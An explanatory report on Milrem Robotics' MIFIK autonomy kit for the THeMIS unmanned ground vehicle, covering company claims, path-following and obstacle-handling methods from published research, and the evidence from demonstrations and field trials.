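# Milrem Robotics' MIFIK autonomy kit: what it does and how far it replaces remote driving

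## What MIFIK is and what Milrem says it does

The Milrem Intelligent Functions Integration Kit (MIFIK) is a package of sensors, a computer and software that lets a military ground vehicle do part of its own driving. The Estonian company Milrem Robotics makes the kit and offers it mainly for the THeMIS, a small tracked unmanned ground vehicle (UGV). People normally drive UGVs like this remotely, watching the vehicle's cameras on a screen. According to Milrem, the kit lets the vehicle drive a planned route by itself, follow a soldier or another vehicle, and find its way around obstacles.

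Most public information about the kit comes from Milrem itself, through a brochure, press releases that trade magazines reprint, and staff remarks at arms fairs. Reporters for Janes, a defence publisher, have described the hardware and confirmed the size of one order, but they too rely largely on company representatives.

### The company and the vehicle

Milrem was founded in 2013 and is based in Tallinn. EDGE Group, a defence company owned by the United Arab Emirates, announced in February 2023 that it had bought a majority stake. The announcement, in EDR Magazine's *EDGE Acquires Majority Stake in Milrem Robotics* (2023), calls the purchase the largest foreign investment in Estonia's defence industry. EDGE was still the majority shareholder in November 2025, according to Grevatt (2025) in *Defense & Security 2025*.

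The THeMIS (Tracked Hybrid Modular Infantry System) weighs about 1.6 tonnes, runs on a diesel engine and batteries, and carries supplies, wounded soldiers, mine-clearing tools or weapons. Milrem Robotics' *Product Brochure* lists a rated payload of 750 kg and a top speed of 20 km/h. In *How MILREM is Redefining Tactical Autonomy with Next-Gen UGVs*, a sponsored article it wrote for Calibre Defence, Milrem says it capped the speed to match the pace of soldiers on foot. The brochure lists an endurance of up to 15 hours, while Savage (2024) gave 8 to 10 in *Sweden acquires THeMIS UGV for trials*. According to Chomsky (2026) in *Milrem Robotics showcases robotic counter-UAS and combat systems for Eastern Flank defence*, the vehicle is in service or in test programmes in 20 countries, and the Netherlands has pledged more than 100 to Ukraine.

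### Ways of driving

In *remote operation*, or teleoperation, a person steers the vehicle continuously over a radio, satellite or cable link. Army Technology's *THeMIS Hybrid Unmanned Ground Vehicle* describes a control station that receives live sensor data from the THeMIS and sends commands back. The operator has to concentrate for the whole drive, and the method works only within range of the link. Milrem Robotics gives that range as up to 10 km for the THeMIS. In the sponsored article, the company claims only "over 1.5 kilometres" for the existing link and says a satellite connection extends the range to hundreds of kilometres.

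In *waypoint navigation*, the operator marks a series of positions on a map, and the vehicle steers itself from one to the next. When Milrem announced its first version, it described a vehicle that follows a predetermined route without an operator controlling it remotely (Ball, 2017, *Milrem Adds Waypoint Navigation to Unmanned Ground Vehicles*). A person still decides where the vehicle should go and may still be watching.

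With *follow-me*, the vehicle follows a walking person or another vehicle. Nobody steers it, but the leader has already chosen a path through the terrain, so the software has fewer decisions to make than on a route given only as points on a map.

Buyers should distinguish obstacle detection from obstacle avoidance, which product literature often treats as the same thing. *Detection* means that the vehicle notices something in its way and stops. Mönch's *Milrem Exhibits Off-Road Autonomy* describes a 2021 Milrem demonstration in which an operator stepped in front of a moving THeMIS and it waited until the path was clear. *Avoidance* means that the vehicle also finds a way past. Van der Hoeven's *MilRem Introduces Autonomy in Military Robots* reports that MIFIK can do this too, going around an obstacle and trying other routes if the path is blocked. The difference matters most when the obstacle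 does not move, such as a fallen tree, because a vehicle with detection alone will wait there until somebody takes over.

### The brochure's list

Milrem describes the kit most fully in an undated brochure, which was probably written between June 2022 and February 2025. The brochure describes a command system that Milrem launched in June 2022, according to ASDNews' *Milrem Robotics Launches Command and Control System for Robotic Systems at Eurosatory* (2022), but omits the Havoc, a larger vehicle that Milrem first showed in February 2025.

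The first group of functions is for the operator, who sets up drives in a map-based mission planner. The operator can plan a mission as a series of waypoints, prepare several routes and missions, and change a route while the vehicle is driving it. The planner accepts open-source maps or others the user prefers, and Milrem Robotics says armies can build it into their existing command software.

The operator can also tie behaviours to a place or an event. According to the trade magazine Unmanned Systems Technology (December/January 2024), these include patrol loops, triggers for returning home, and switches between routes or missions. Neither account lists the events. The obvious one to ask about would be loss of the radio link, because the vehicle would then have to act without instructions from the operator.

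The second group of functions concerns the vehicle. If the software works, the vehicle can patrol in a loop, backtrack (presumably along the path just driven) and return home, which are all variations on driving a stored route. It can also keep out of areas the operator has marked as forbidden, follow the operator or a convoy, and monitor its own internal safety.

Milrem makes two other claims that are more ambitious but less fully explained. One is that the vehicle can solve "stuck" situations (quotation marks in the original). Milrem does not say whether "stuck" means that the tracks are spinning in mud or that the software finds no passable way forward even though the tracks grip. Reversing and trying another line might fix the second problem but do little for the first.

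The other is that the vehicle can operate in a "GNSS denied environment", where jamming, terrain or buildings make satellite positioning such as GPS unreliable. This claim appears in the brochure's list for the THeMIS. A separate page offers MIFIK for vehicles in general, and its list repeats obstacle avoidance, forbidden areas and the "stuck" function but omits driving without satellite positioning. The omission may be an editing mistake, but anyone who wants the kit for a different vehicle would do well to ask about it.

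Milrem goes further than the list in promotional text for a 2023 exhibition in Thailand, which Defence Industry Europe (2023) published. The company credits the kit with "drastically reducing the need for human intervention" but gives no figures for how much intervention is needed with or without the kit.

### Hardware and host vehicles

The best description of the equipment comes from *Milrem Robotics launches Havoc combat UGV* (Santos, 2025). According to Santos, the kit on the Havoc, an eight-wheeled combat UGV, includes lidar, day and night cameras and thermal imagers spread across the vehicle's body, and the same kit goes on the THeMIS. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Thermal imagers register heat, so they can pick out a person or a warm engine in the dark.

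Sverker Svärdby, then Milrem's industrial partnership director, told Unmanned Systems Technology that a computer runs the company's algorithms to turn sensor data into "driving directions, movements and obstacle detection and avoidance". In the brochure, Milrem also mentions "advanced sensor fusion", which combines readings from different sensors into one picture, and "deep learning algorithms", which learn from examples.

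The kit's use of lidar is slightly at odds with an earlier comment by Henri Kuuste, Milrem's system architect, who told Ball in 2017 that many military scenarios rule out both satellite positioning and "clearly visible active sensors". Lidar is an active sensor because it sends out light, which an enemy with the right equipment may be able to see. The cameras and thermal imagers don't reveal the vehicle in this way, but Milrem has not said whether the kit can drive on them alone.

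From early on, Milrem has presented the kit as suitable for other vehicles too. In 2020 it spoke of other unmanned vehicles, and the brochure adds crewed vehicles and "legacy assets", meaning older vehicles that an army already owns. This is plausible in principle, since a sensor and computer package need not depend much on who built the chassis. But the software has to control steering, throttle and brakes, and it needs data on how the vehicle turns, how quickly it stops and what it can climb. An old truck with mechanical controls would need considerable conversion first.

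There seems to be no public record of a finished MIFIK installation on another maker's vehicle. The closest thing to one is a memorandum of understanding that Milrem signed with Hanwha Defence Australia in October 2026, which includes an option to integrate MIFIK with Hanwha's Redback and Huntsman families of armoured vehicles, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Hanwha and Milrem Robotics to cooperate on UGVs* (2026). Hanwha has bought a THeMIS, but it may not use the option for its own vehicles.

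An earlier candidate was an eight-wheeled robotic vehicle from Nimr, another EDGE company, which planned to draw on Milrem's expertise. Butterworth (2023) reported in *IDEX 2023* that Nimr's chief executive called it a "concept to test user reaction". For now, only Milrem's own statements support the claim that MIFIK fits third-party vehicles.

### From first name to current product

Milrem was working on self-driving before it named the kit, and announced waypoint navigation for the THeMIS in December 2017. The name MIFIK was in public use by early November 2020, when the company announced that it had shown the kit to the Italian Army the week before. The press release, published by I-Connect007 as *Milrem Robotics Demonstrates Autonomous THeMIS UGV to Italian Army* (2020), gives waypoint navigation and follow-me as examples of the kit's functions.

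In August 2021 Milrem's chief executive, Kuldar Väärsi, told the press that several THeMIS users would receive MIFIK that year. He also promised that "certified autonomous and intelligent functions" would be part of the vehicle's basic configuration from 2022, with annual updates. He did not name the users or the certifier in the statement, which Mönch printed.

The kit does not seem to have become standard in later sales. When Sweden ordered a THeMIS in June 2024, Milrem announced that the vehicle would come with MIFIK, which it would probably not have mentioned if every THeMIS had it. Army Technology also describes the kit as an extra. Väärsi may have meant a smaller set of functions for the basic vehicle.

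A company spokesperson confirmed to Savage that Sweden had ordered a single vehicle, which the country's procurement agency, defence research agency and armed forces were to use for trials. The second named customer, the US Army's Cold Regions Research and Engineering Laboratory, acquired a THeMIS with MIFIK in March 2025 to study it in Arctic conditions, according to a Milrem release in Joint Forces News' *US CRREL Acquires Milrem THeMIS UGV with MIFIK* (2025). These purchases show that competent institutions found the kit worth examining, but not that an army relies on it for routine work.

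The Havoc, a much faster vehicle than the THeMIS, also uses the kit. EDGE presented the Havoc in Abu Dhabi in February 2025, and Milrem officially launched it at the DSEI arms fair in London that September. In its sponsored article, Milrem gives the Havoc a top speed of 110 km/h on roads and 50 km/h off them, against 20 km/h for the THeMIS. The Havoc's figures are the vehicle's limits, not measures of how fast the software can drive it.

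At the same fair Milrem introduced ARCOS, the Autonomous & Robotic Control Suite. This software shows users where their vehicles are, helps them plan missions and lets one operator manage several UGVs and their payloads, according to the company release in EDR Magazine's *Milrem Robotics Launches ARCOS-Next Gen Command Suite for Collaborative Robotic Operations* (2025). MIFIK is installed on the vehicle and drives it. Presumably an operator assigns a task in ARCOS and MIFIK carries it out, but the release does not mention MIFIK. Both products include tools for planning missions, and it is unclear how Milrem divides that work between them.

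Before ARCOS, Milrem had a command system from 2022. Savage (2022) reported in *Eurosatory 2022* that it let an operator monitor and remotely control up to six unmanned vehicles. The brochure rates this earlier system's software, not MIFIK, on ALFUS, a US scale for autonomy.

ARCOS has not replaced the name MIFIK. Milrem put ARCOS at the centre of its display at the Eurosatory arms fair in June 2026, but Chomsky still listed MIFIK as the company's autonomy kit. The Hanwha agreement four months later also uses the older name.

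### What Milrem has not published

The brochure and press releases give no speed for a vehicle driving itself. A THeMIS at top speed would finish a 10 km supply run in half an hour. If the software had to slow the vehicle to 5 km/h to sense its surroundings reliably, the trip would take two hours, and a commander might prefer a remote driver.

They also don't give the distance between interventions, the moments when a person has to take over. Milrem's feature list is compatible with one intervention every 500 metres or one every 50 km. At 500 metres, there would be 20 on that same run, and somebody would have to be on call with a working link throughout. A single operator could look after several vehicles if the distance were 50 km.

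The sensor models are also missing, so an engineer can't use their range and resolution to estimate whether the vehicle would detect a wire fence or a ditch in time to stop. The software design is just as unclear, because "deep learning" might mean a program that only labels what the cameras see and leaves conventional code to plan the path, or one that chooses the path itself. A labeling program could misidentify tall grass as a wall and stop the vehicle for no reason. If the program chooses the path, it could make a bad choice that is much harder to trace, and a buyer would have to test for it differently.

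## How the vehicle follows a route, follows a person and deals with obstacles

Milrem does not publish MIFIK's code, so outsiders can't check how the kit steers. The best substitute is work by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), which turned a THeMIS into a self-driving research vehicle. *Making the Milrem Themis UGV ready for autonomous operations* (Mathiassen, Baksaas et al., 2021) gives the equations that FFI's controller uses to keep this vehicle on its path. MIFIK may work differently, but any driving software for the THeMIS has to turn a position on a map into a speed for each of the two tracks.

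### From the map to the tracks

FFI first had to fit the vehicle with a lidar, three cameras, a satellite receiver, a radar that measures speed over the ground, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses acceleration and rotation. It also added two computers to control the vehicle and interpret the sensor data.

The lidar, cameras, IMU and radar are mounted on one rigid aluminium bar and use a single clock. At the THeMIS's top speed of 20 km/h, an error of a tenth of a second in a lidar scan's time stamp would make the software place a tree more than half a metre from where it stands. FFI put the satellite antennas elsewhere on the vehicle, partly because other sensors had spoiled reception in an earlier project.

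Milrem supplied a software interface that gave FFI's computer the same control over the vehicle as Milrem's remote controller gives a person. FFI's software could steer, start the generator and switch on the lights, while Milrem's low-level controller still ran the tracks. An army with this interface could therefore put other driving software on a THeMIS instead of using MIFIK.

In a 2022 report, FFI describes the full navigation process it planned for the vehicle. An operator picks a destination on a map, and a route planner finds a rough route from stored terrain and road data, favouring easy ground. A motion planner then plans an exact path for the next short stretch, avoiding any obstacles the sensors have found. It replans every few seconds because the sensor map is most accurate close to the vehicle. A path follower compares the vehicle's position with the planned path and calculates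 the track speeds. At the time of the report, FFI had tested the modules separately but not together.

### Staying on the path

The path follower treats the vehicle as a *unicycle*, which can drive forwards or backwards and turn but can't slide sideways:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \omega$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the vehicle's position, $\theta$ is its heading, $v$ is its forward speed and $\omega$ is its turn rate. A dot over a symbol means its rate of change.

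Each waypoint has a position and a heading, and the software joins waypoints with smooth curves. The vehicle reverses if the next waypoint lies behind it. If two waypoints share a position but have different headings, the vehicle turns on the spot.

The software then imagines a reference vehicle on the curve, level with the real one, and measures how far the real vehicle is to the side ($y_e$) and how far its heading is off ($\theta_e$). The steering law turns these two errors into a turn rate:

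$$\omega = \omega_n - \left(k_2 v_n y_e + k_3 |v_n| \tan\theta_e\right)\cos^2\theta_e$$

Here, $\omega_n$ is the turn rate the path requires, which is zero on a straight line, and $v_n$ is the reference vehicle's speed. The *gains* $k_2$ and $k_3$ set how strongly the software reacts to each error. FFI used 0.1 for the sideways error and 0.7 for the heading error.

Two more formulas convert the turn rate into track speeds, where $L$ is the distance between the tracks:

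$$v_\text{right} = v + \frac{\omega L}{2}, \qquad v_\text{left} = v - \frac{\omega L}{2}$$

Suppose the vehicle is following a straight path at 1 m/s, pointing parallel to the path but 2 m to its left. The heading error and $\omega_n$ are zero, so the turn rate is $-0.1 \times 1 \times 2 = -0.2$ radians per second, or about 11 degrees per second to the right. If the tracks are 2 m apart (an illustrative value), the right track runs at 0.8 m/s and the left at 1.2 m/s.

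As the vehicle turns towards the line, the heading term starts to oppose the turn, and the vehicle gradually straightens out. According to the equations, it would be about 0.4 m from the line after 10 m of driving and less than 10 cm away after 20 m, without overshooting. If FFI raised $k_2$ much above 0.12 without changing $k_3$, the vehicle would overshoot the line.

The method stops working if the heading is more than 90 degrees off, and FFI's settings don't let the software pick a new reference point more than 5 m from the vehicle. If the vehicle strays that far, a person or another program has to bring it back.

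Mathiassen and colleagues tested the controller in a simulation of the vehicle on even grass. The route was over 160 m long and included reversing and a turn on the spot. The largest errors were 0.26 m sideways and about 10 degrees in heading. Milrem Robotics lists the THeMIS as 1.82 to 2.2 m wide, so a sideways error of that size would be acceptable on a 3 m track but awkward between closely spaced trees.

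The team then drove the real vehicle along straight lines of 30 to 40 m, on a slight slope covered in about 10 cm of wet snow. It started on the line or 0.5 m or 2 m to the side. The errors shrank towards zero, as they had in simulation, but the measurements were noisier, mainly because of the navigation system. These runs confirm that the controller works at 1 m/s on simple paths, but they didn't include obstacles or speeds near the vehicle's maximum.

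The main weakness of the unicycle model is that it ignores slip. A tracked vehicle turns by dragging its tracks partly sideways over the ground, and the amount of slip depends on the surface. *How extending the kinematic model affects path following in off-road terrain* (Tisland, Baksaas and Mathiassen, 2022) compares a conventional controller with two that compensate for such effects. All three did reasonably well on uneven sand, but the two that compensate had the smallest sideways errors.

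*DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (2025) measured the effect of the ground more systematically. Researchers drove two wheeled robots, weighing 75 and 470 kg, for nearly 15 km in total over asphalt, grass, gravel, sand, mud and ice. They recorded the speeds reachable on each surface and how unpredictably the robots responded to commands. A buyer could reasonably ask Milrem for similar figures, since a single average for path accuracy could hide poor results on mud or ice.

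### Following a person

Milrem has not explained how MIFIK's follow-me function works. A typical research robot detects people with a camera or lidar, picks out the person it is following and estimates their position. It then adjusts its speed and steering to keep a set distance. Between sightings, the software predicts the person's next position from their recent movement.

Prediction works for a second or two but can fail badly when the leader stays out of sight. If the software assumes that a person keeps walking in a straight line, it may predict a path through a wall. *Human-Aware Target Tracking and Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that switches to a map after losing its target and searches the routes the person could have taken. This should help most in places with few routes, such as buildings, and less in a forest, where a soldier who disappears behind a tree could have gone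 in almost any direction.

The robot in *RPF-Search* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) needs no prepared map because it builds one while following a person. If it loses the person, it searches the most likely places first. If another pedestrian blocks its view, it can follow or overtake that pedestrian.

The software also has to recognise the leader again. The method in *Follow Everything* (2025) stores the clearest view of the leader at each of several distances, because a person looks different at 3 m than at 20 m. Soldiers' identical uniforms probably make recognition harder. A leader can carry a beacon instead, but one that transmits may reveal the leader's position.

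Lidar carries the same risk. According to TalTech, the technical university in Tallinn, a local start-up called Ragnarok Robotics is therefore developing a vehicle that uses only cameras to follow people through forest.

A tether avoids most of these problems. Milrem seems to have shown one, since the video listing *Themis Ugv Intelligent Functions Follow Me* includes a clip titled "Tethered follow-me". There seems to be no public account of how the tether works.

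The robot maker Husarion explains its own person-following system on a product page, *Follow Me*. The operator clips a cord to a belt or holds it, and two sensors on the robot measure how much cord has run out and in which direction it points, which together give the operator's position. The system needs no radio link and works in darkness, fog and snow.

The cord has a working radius of 5 m and can snag on branches. If it comes loose, the robot stops. The basic version does not detect obstacles, because Husarion leaves the operator to choose a drivable path.

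Husarion offers two ways of following, and the difference matters for any follow-me system. In direct mode the robot heads straight for the operator, so it may drive into a pond that the operator has just walked around. In path mode it follows the path the operator walked, which is safer if the vehicle fits wherever the operator went, but a THeMIS is about 2 m wide and often won't fit.

### Retracing a route or finding a new one

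Retracing a recorded route is much easier for a vehicle than finding a new one. Somebody has already shown that the ground is passable, so the software mainly has to work out where the vehicle is and correct its errors. On a new route, the software also has to judge every stretch of ground ahead. MIFIK's backtracking function probably retraces a recorded route. "Return home" could mean either retracing the vehicle's path or taking a new one.

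Researchers call the easier method *teach and repeat*. *Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests* (Baril, Deschênes and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of it in a snowy forest north of Québec City. A person first drove the robot along a trail while it built a three-dimensional lidar map. On later runs the robot matched new scans to the map to find its position.

Over 14 repeat runs totalling 18.8 km, people had to step in four times, or once every 4.7 km on average, three times because the robot lost its position and once because its battery ran out. Falling snow had little effect, but snow building up on the ground changed the shape of the surroundings and made them harder to match to the map. An army may therefore have to record a supply route again after snow builds up.

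In *Topological mapping for traversability-aware long-range navigation in off-road terrain*, Tremblay, Alhosh and colleagues (2024) gave a robot the harder task of driving through forest without a trail or a taught route. To train the system, they first drove 8.5 km manually and labelled 3,855 possible connections between points as passable or not. The robot then explored two forest sites of 400 square metres each, driving about 700 m in total. The two studies used different robots and terrain, so the distances aren't directly comparable, but they give an idea of how much more preparation a new route can take.

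At ELROB 2026, a European trial for land robots, an operator walked a course of about 300 m in Swiss hill country, and Husarion's robot then drove the recorded route by itself. The company says the robot completed one full cycle, with one safety intervention on a steep section. A barricaded gate stopped the second cycle because the product can't plan a way around a blockage.

### Turning lidar points into passable ground

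A vehicle needs a map of the ground around it to leave a recorded path safely. Lidar provides a cloud of points, each marking where a laser pulse hit something. The software uses the vehicle's position and tilt to place the points on a common map, then divides the map into cells. It estimates the height of the ground in each cell, checks for steep slopes, steps and objects, and gives the cell a drivability score. The motion planner uses these scores to choose a path.

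Lidar points are sparser than they look in pictures of lidar maps. FFI's lidar spreads 64 beams over a vertical angle of about 33 degrees, so at 20 m neighbouring beams are about 18 cm apart, and a thin horizontal wire can lie between them. The software fills some gaps by combining scans as the vehicle moves, but errors in the vehicle's estimated position blur the combined map.

Tall grass causes the opposite problem. The laser hits the blades and returns a dense, upright block of points, much as it would from a wall. Software that measures only shape and treats everything as rigid will mark the grass as impassable, even though a 1.6-tonne vehicle could flatten it. Setting the software to ignore soft-looking obstacles is risky, because the grass may hide a rock or a stump. Tremblay and colleagues also point out that open space can be dangerous, for example where there is water or mud.

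*Online Adaptive Traversability Estimation through Interaction for Unstructured, Densely Vegetated Environments* (Ruetz, Lawrance and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns from physical contact with vegetation. Its software divides the surroundings into small cubes and records how the laser pulses behave in each one. An operator drives the robot through vegetation by remote control and marks collisions, so the software learns which plants give way. The software then estimates whether each cube is passable and converts the result into a flat map for the planner.

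The robot adapted to a new environment with as little as 8 minutes of driving data. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, which was enough for it to navigate safely in the team's tests. A military user would still need someone to collect new data by driving the vehicle into bushes whenever the vegetation changed much.

Cameras can add information that shape alone doesn't provide. *TRACE* (Saucedo, Kunnath and colleagues, 2026) used a model that matches parts of an image to written descriptions. The model compares each part with phrases for good ground, such as "trail", and bad ground, such as "fallen log". The software combines the scores and lowers the result where there is little evidence either way. In one comparison, a method using only lidar mistook a sloping rock for passable ground and could not find the edges of a path in dense grass, while the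 new method handled both.

The team also tested the system on a wheeled robot in northern Sweden, where it followed an overgrown forest road and a narrow hiking trail. The system is good at spotting signs that others have passed that way, so these tests don't show how it would perform in forest without a trail.

Radar might help detect objects hidden behind leaves. Gusland, Torvik and colleagues (2019) developed a radar at FFI for this purpose, to complement lidar and cameras, and describe it in *Imaging radar for navigation and surveillance on an autonomous unmanned ground vehicle*. But like lidar, it emits a signal that an enemy may detect.

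### Stopping and going around

Stopping is the simpler response to an obstacle. The software only has to check whether something is in the vehicle's path and brake early enough. If the software takes half a second to react and the vehicle slows by 3 m/s every second (both illustrative values), the vehicle needs about 0.7 m to stop from 1 m/s and almost 8 m from 20 km/h. The sensors have to detect the obstacle from at least that far away, which is one reason self-driving vehicles often go slowly off-road.

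Milrem's 2021 demonstration, in which an operator was in the vehicle's way, tested only this response. The THeMIS was on its way home at the time, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Off Road UGV Demonstrates Intelligent Autonomous Functions* (2021), and didn't need to plan a new path.

To go around an obstacle, the software needs a reliable map of the ground on both sides and a planner that can compare possible paths. A planner that minimises distance alone might choose a short path through a bog. _Path Planning for UGVs Based on Traversability Hybrid A*_ (Thoresen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner developed at FFI that considers both distance and how hard the ground is to cross. With this planner, a vehicle drove itself up to 270 m through rough terrain.

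Obstacle size also affects which planner has to respond. A motion planner can steer around a fallen branch using the map from the vehicle's sensors. If a stream blocks the way and the nearest crossing is 300 m off, the route planner has to find another route, and its stored map may not show the crossing. A convincing test of MIFIK's obstacle avoidance would include a blockage too wide for the sensors to detect a way around.

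### Driving without satellite positioning

According to the brochure, a THeMIS with MIFIK can operate without satellite positioning. This could mean several things, because some functions depend on satellite positioning more than others. Follow-me needs only the leader's position relative to the vehicle. To retrace a route, the vehicle has to match its surroundings to those it recorded. Following waypoints without satellite positioning is harder, because an operator sets them as coordinates on a map and the vehicle has to work out its own coordinates some other way.

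An IMU can fill in for a while. The software adds up the measured accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get distance, but small errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² would put the position off by 18 m after one minute. A ground-speed radar helps because it measures speed directly, even when the tracks slip. The one on FFI's vehicle is accurate to 0.5%, which by itself would cause an error of up to 5 m after 1 km. A heading error of one degree would add about 17 m of sideways error over the same distance.

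Another method is *lidar odometry*, which compares successive scans to work out how far the vehicle has moved. *Odyssey* (2025), a collection of driving data for testing such methods, notes that lidar odometry and inertial navigation both accumulate errors, even when software combines the two methods. Matching scans to an earlier map can correct these errors, but someone must first map the area, which is much easier on a friendly supply route than on ground the army has never visited.

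Trees disturb satellite signals even when no one is jamming them. For this reason, Baril and colleagues found satellite positioning unsuitable for navigation on narrow forest trails.

Dirt can also be a problem. In RoboticsTomorrow's *Milrem Robotics Brings Autonomous Warfare Capabilities to the Battlefield* (2017), Milrem's Henri Kuuste listed it with jamming and damage as a constant factor in developing for military use. Radar works better than cameras or lidar in dust, bad weather and poor light. But in *Pushing Radar Odometry Beyond the Pavement*, Kolhe, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain that estimating a vehicle's movement by radar is difficult off-road because the vehicle pitches and rolls, the ground reflects the signal, and there are few stable features to track. They improved results on difficult routes by correcting for the vehicle's motion and adding IMU data.

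Researchers are still comparing these options. *One year in a forest* (2026) evaluates lidar, radar and camera methods in subarctic forest against a baseline that uses only the vehicle's internal motion sensors. *Development of off-road autonomy for unmanned ground vehicles* (Thoresen, Baksaas and colleagues, 2026) reports that FFI's newest software for its THeMIS navigates with onboard sensors and local maps, without precise satellite positioning, but still struggles in dense vegetation.

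## What the demonstrations and field trials showed

Milrem has been showing self-driving THeMIS vehicles to armies since 2017. It ran the earliest demonstrations itself and chose the tasks. Later the THeMIS appeared at events run by armed forces, with harder tasks and outside observers. No organiser seems to have published measurements of MIFIK's driving from any of these events, so most of the detail comes from press releases and a few reporters. FFI, which runs its own software on a THeMIS, has reported its results most frankly.

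### Milrem's own demonstrations

In December 2017, a THeMIS drove a predetermined route at an Estonian Defence Forces firing range near Tapa without anyone steering it. Milrem Robotics alone assessed the result, and its announcement gives no distance, speed or number of attempts. The company suggested using the function for perimeter patrols, which is reasonable because a patrol repeats a route that somebody has already checked.

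The next well-documented demonstration, in August 2021, used two THeMIS vehicles and MIFIK. *Milrem Robotics demonstrates off-road autonomy* (Valpolini, 2021) gives the company's account. One vehicle followed a walking operator along a path with various obstacles. The operator then drove that vehicle by remote control, staying within sight of it, while the second vehicle followed it from waypoint to waypoint. The operator then used MIFIK's mission planner to send the second vehicle home. When the operator stepped in front of it on the way, the vehicle stopped, waited for the operator to pass and continued.

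On the first drive, the vehicle followed a person who had already chosen a way past the obstacles. Milrem doesn't say what the obstacles were or whether the vehicle ever had to leave the leader's path, so the demonstration showed that it could detect and stop, but not that it could go around an obstacle. A standing adult is also much easier to detect than a wire or a ditch.

The second step is the most interesting for anyone short of drivers, because one person moved two vehicles while steering only one. Milrem has not said how far the vehicles drove or how large a gap the second one kept.

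### The iMUGS demonstrations

The 2021 drive was part of the first demonstration of iMUGS (integrated Modular Unmanned Ground System), a project to develop a European standard for unmanned ground systems. Milrem led the project, which brought together 13 organisations from seven countries. It cost €32.6 million, and the EU paid about 93% of that, according to the European Commission's *The iMUGS Consortium demonstrates autonomous missions with robotic systems* (2022).

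A demonstration in Finland in March 2022 mainly tested communications in Arctic conditions. In *iMUGS conducts Arctic demonstration, readies for swarming and autonomy trials* (Savage, 2022), Martin Jõesaar, who ran the project office, said the systems coped relatively well but snow obstructed the radio link. The operator's picture lagged slightly, and Jõesaar questioned whether it was truly live. He gave no figure for the lag, but if it were half a second, a THeMIS at its top speed of 20 km/h would be almost 3 m ahead of its position on the screen.

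The final demonstration, at the Lehnin training area near Berlin in December 2022, was the most ambitious. Three THeMIS vehicles scouted the area as an autonomous group before German troops moved in (Stronell, *EU's iMUGS programme conducts final technology demonstration*). Jõesaar said afterwards that the vehicles had avoided obstacles and shared information.

Several companies had built the driving system, so this does not supply the missing evidence that MIFIK can go around obstacles. Valpolini reports in *The IMUGS I project* that the French company Safran developed the system's backbone and some of the sensing, including the detection of roads and pedestrians. Nexter, also French, adapted the lidar-based obstacle avoidance from one of its own products. The German company Diehl Defence concentrated on a follow mode that used only cameras and no GPS, according to its release in Joint Forces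 News' *iMUGS Demonstration On Lehnin Training Area* (2022). Milrem also worked on the driving functions, but the Commission does not say which parts Milrem wrote.

Multinational projects often divide work among the participating countries, so Milrem's use of Nexter's obstacle avoidance may have had little to do with the quality of Milrem's own.

The consortium had to submit a final technical report and a final performance report to the Commission. PESCO's *Integrated Unmanned Ground System (iUGS)*, a leaflet from the EU's framework for joint defence projects, lists both as completed. As project leader, Milrem should be able to tell a serious customer what they contain. In PESCO's *Integrated Unmanned Ground Systems (iUGS)*, Ats Janno of Estonia's defence ministry, who coordinated the related PESCO project, named integrating and testing autonomous functions among that project's hardest phases.

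Milrem also coordinates a successor, iMUGS2, which runs from 2025 to 2028 with a budget of €55 million, according to the Royal Military Academy's *iMUGS2*.

### The Estonian trials of June 2023

MIFIK's most demanding public test took place on 28 and 29 June 2023 at Läsna, about an hour from Tallinn. The Estonian Military Academy organised the trials with the Estonian Defence Forces, and specialists from Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the UK supervised them. Eleven developers from nine countries took part. Milrem entered a THeMIS with MIFIK, and the academy scheduled the iMUGS team as a separate entrant.

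According to the Estonian Military Academy's programme, the first day covered roads and open fields, and the second covered high grass and forest. Each vehicle had three scenarios a day, with 20 minutes for each, and was to complete them by itself or with as little help as possible. Teams could load up to ten waypoints in advance, which gave the vehicle a rough route, but it had to find its own way between the points. This is fairly easy on a road, but in a forest the straight line between waypoints may run through a thicket.

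Within days, Milrem issued a statement saying the THeMIS had "excelled" in the trials (Army Recognition, *Milrem Robotics' THeMIS UGV excelles at unprecedented ground robotics autonomy trials*, 2023). Väärsi, the chief executive, spoke of "a really mature autonomous system" that succeeded "even in the densest forest". He also called autonomy development a marathon and promised further work on reliability. The company gave no completion times, distances or number of interventions.

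Elisabeth Gosselin-Malo, who watched the trials for Defense News, described a more mixed result in an article on C4ISRNET. Most vehicles did relatively well on open roads, where they needed little manual driving, but forest and tall plants caused much more trouble. Company representatives told her that in one scenario, trees and plants more than a metre high had confused their vehicles' lidar. The robots stopped and turned left and right, unable to map their surroundings or find a way forward. Operators ended up driving many of them remotely through such patches.

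The article does not identify these vehicles. Gosselin-Malo saw the THeMIS cross dense vegetation and bumpy, sandy ground and pass between the trees of a small forest while a team of operators followed it, but she does not say whether it was steering itself.

Her account and Milrem's can both be true. The THeMIS may have been one of the vehicles that got through without help. Or, since the trial allowed operators to step in, Milrem may count a run as a success if the vehicle reached the end with an operator's help.

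Company statements about trials can omit problems, as one from Rheinmetall, a German competitor, did. In *Rheinmetall on UGV Autonomy Trials in Estonia* (2023), a release published by Joint Forces News, the company praised its vehicle's "limited driver intervention" and called itself a world leader in autonomous technology. But one of its managers, Etienne Rancourt, had told Defense News that the trees acted as a sort of wall for the vehicles' sensors, especially on the second day. The release doesn't mention this, or the weaker GPS signals that Rheinmetall and a Czech university team reported in the woods.

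Even a perfect performance at Läsna would have left a lot open, because the trials were short. Six scenarios of 20 minutes add up to two hours. At 5 km/h, an illustrative speed, a vehicle would cover 10 km in that time. If interventions occur at random and on average once every $m$ kilometres, the chance of driving $d$ kilometres without one is

$$P = e^{-d/m}$$

A vehicle that needs one intervention every 3.3 km on average has about a 5% chance of completing all 10 km without help. If it needs one every 10 km, the chance is 37%. A vehicle that typically needs help once on a 10 km supply run could therefore, by chance, have completed the 10 km at Läsna without any.

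Two days was also too short to show much about durability. Markus Otsus, who coordinated the trials for the academy, told Defense News that few UGVs had been "out in the wild for months on end". More than half of the vehicles at Läsna were still prototypes, although the THeMIS was not.

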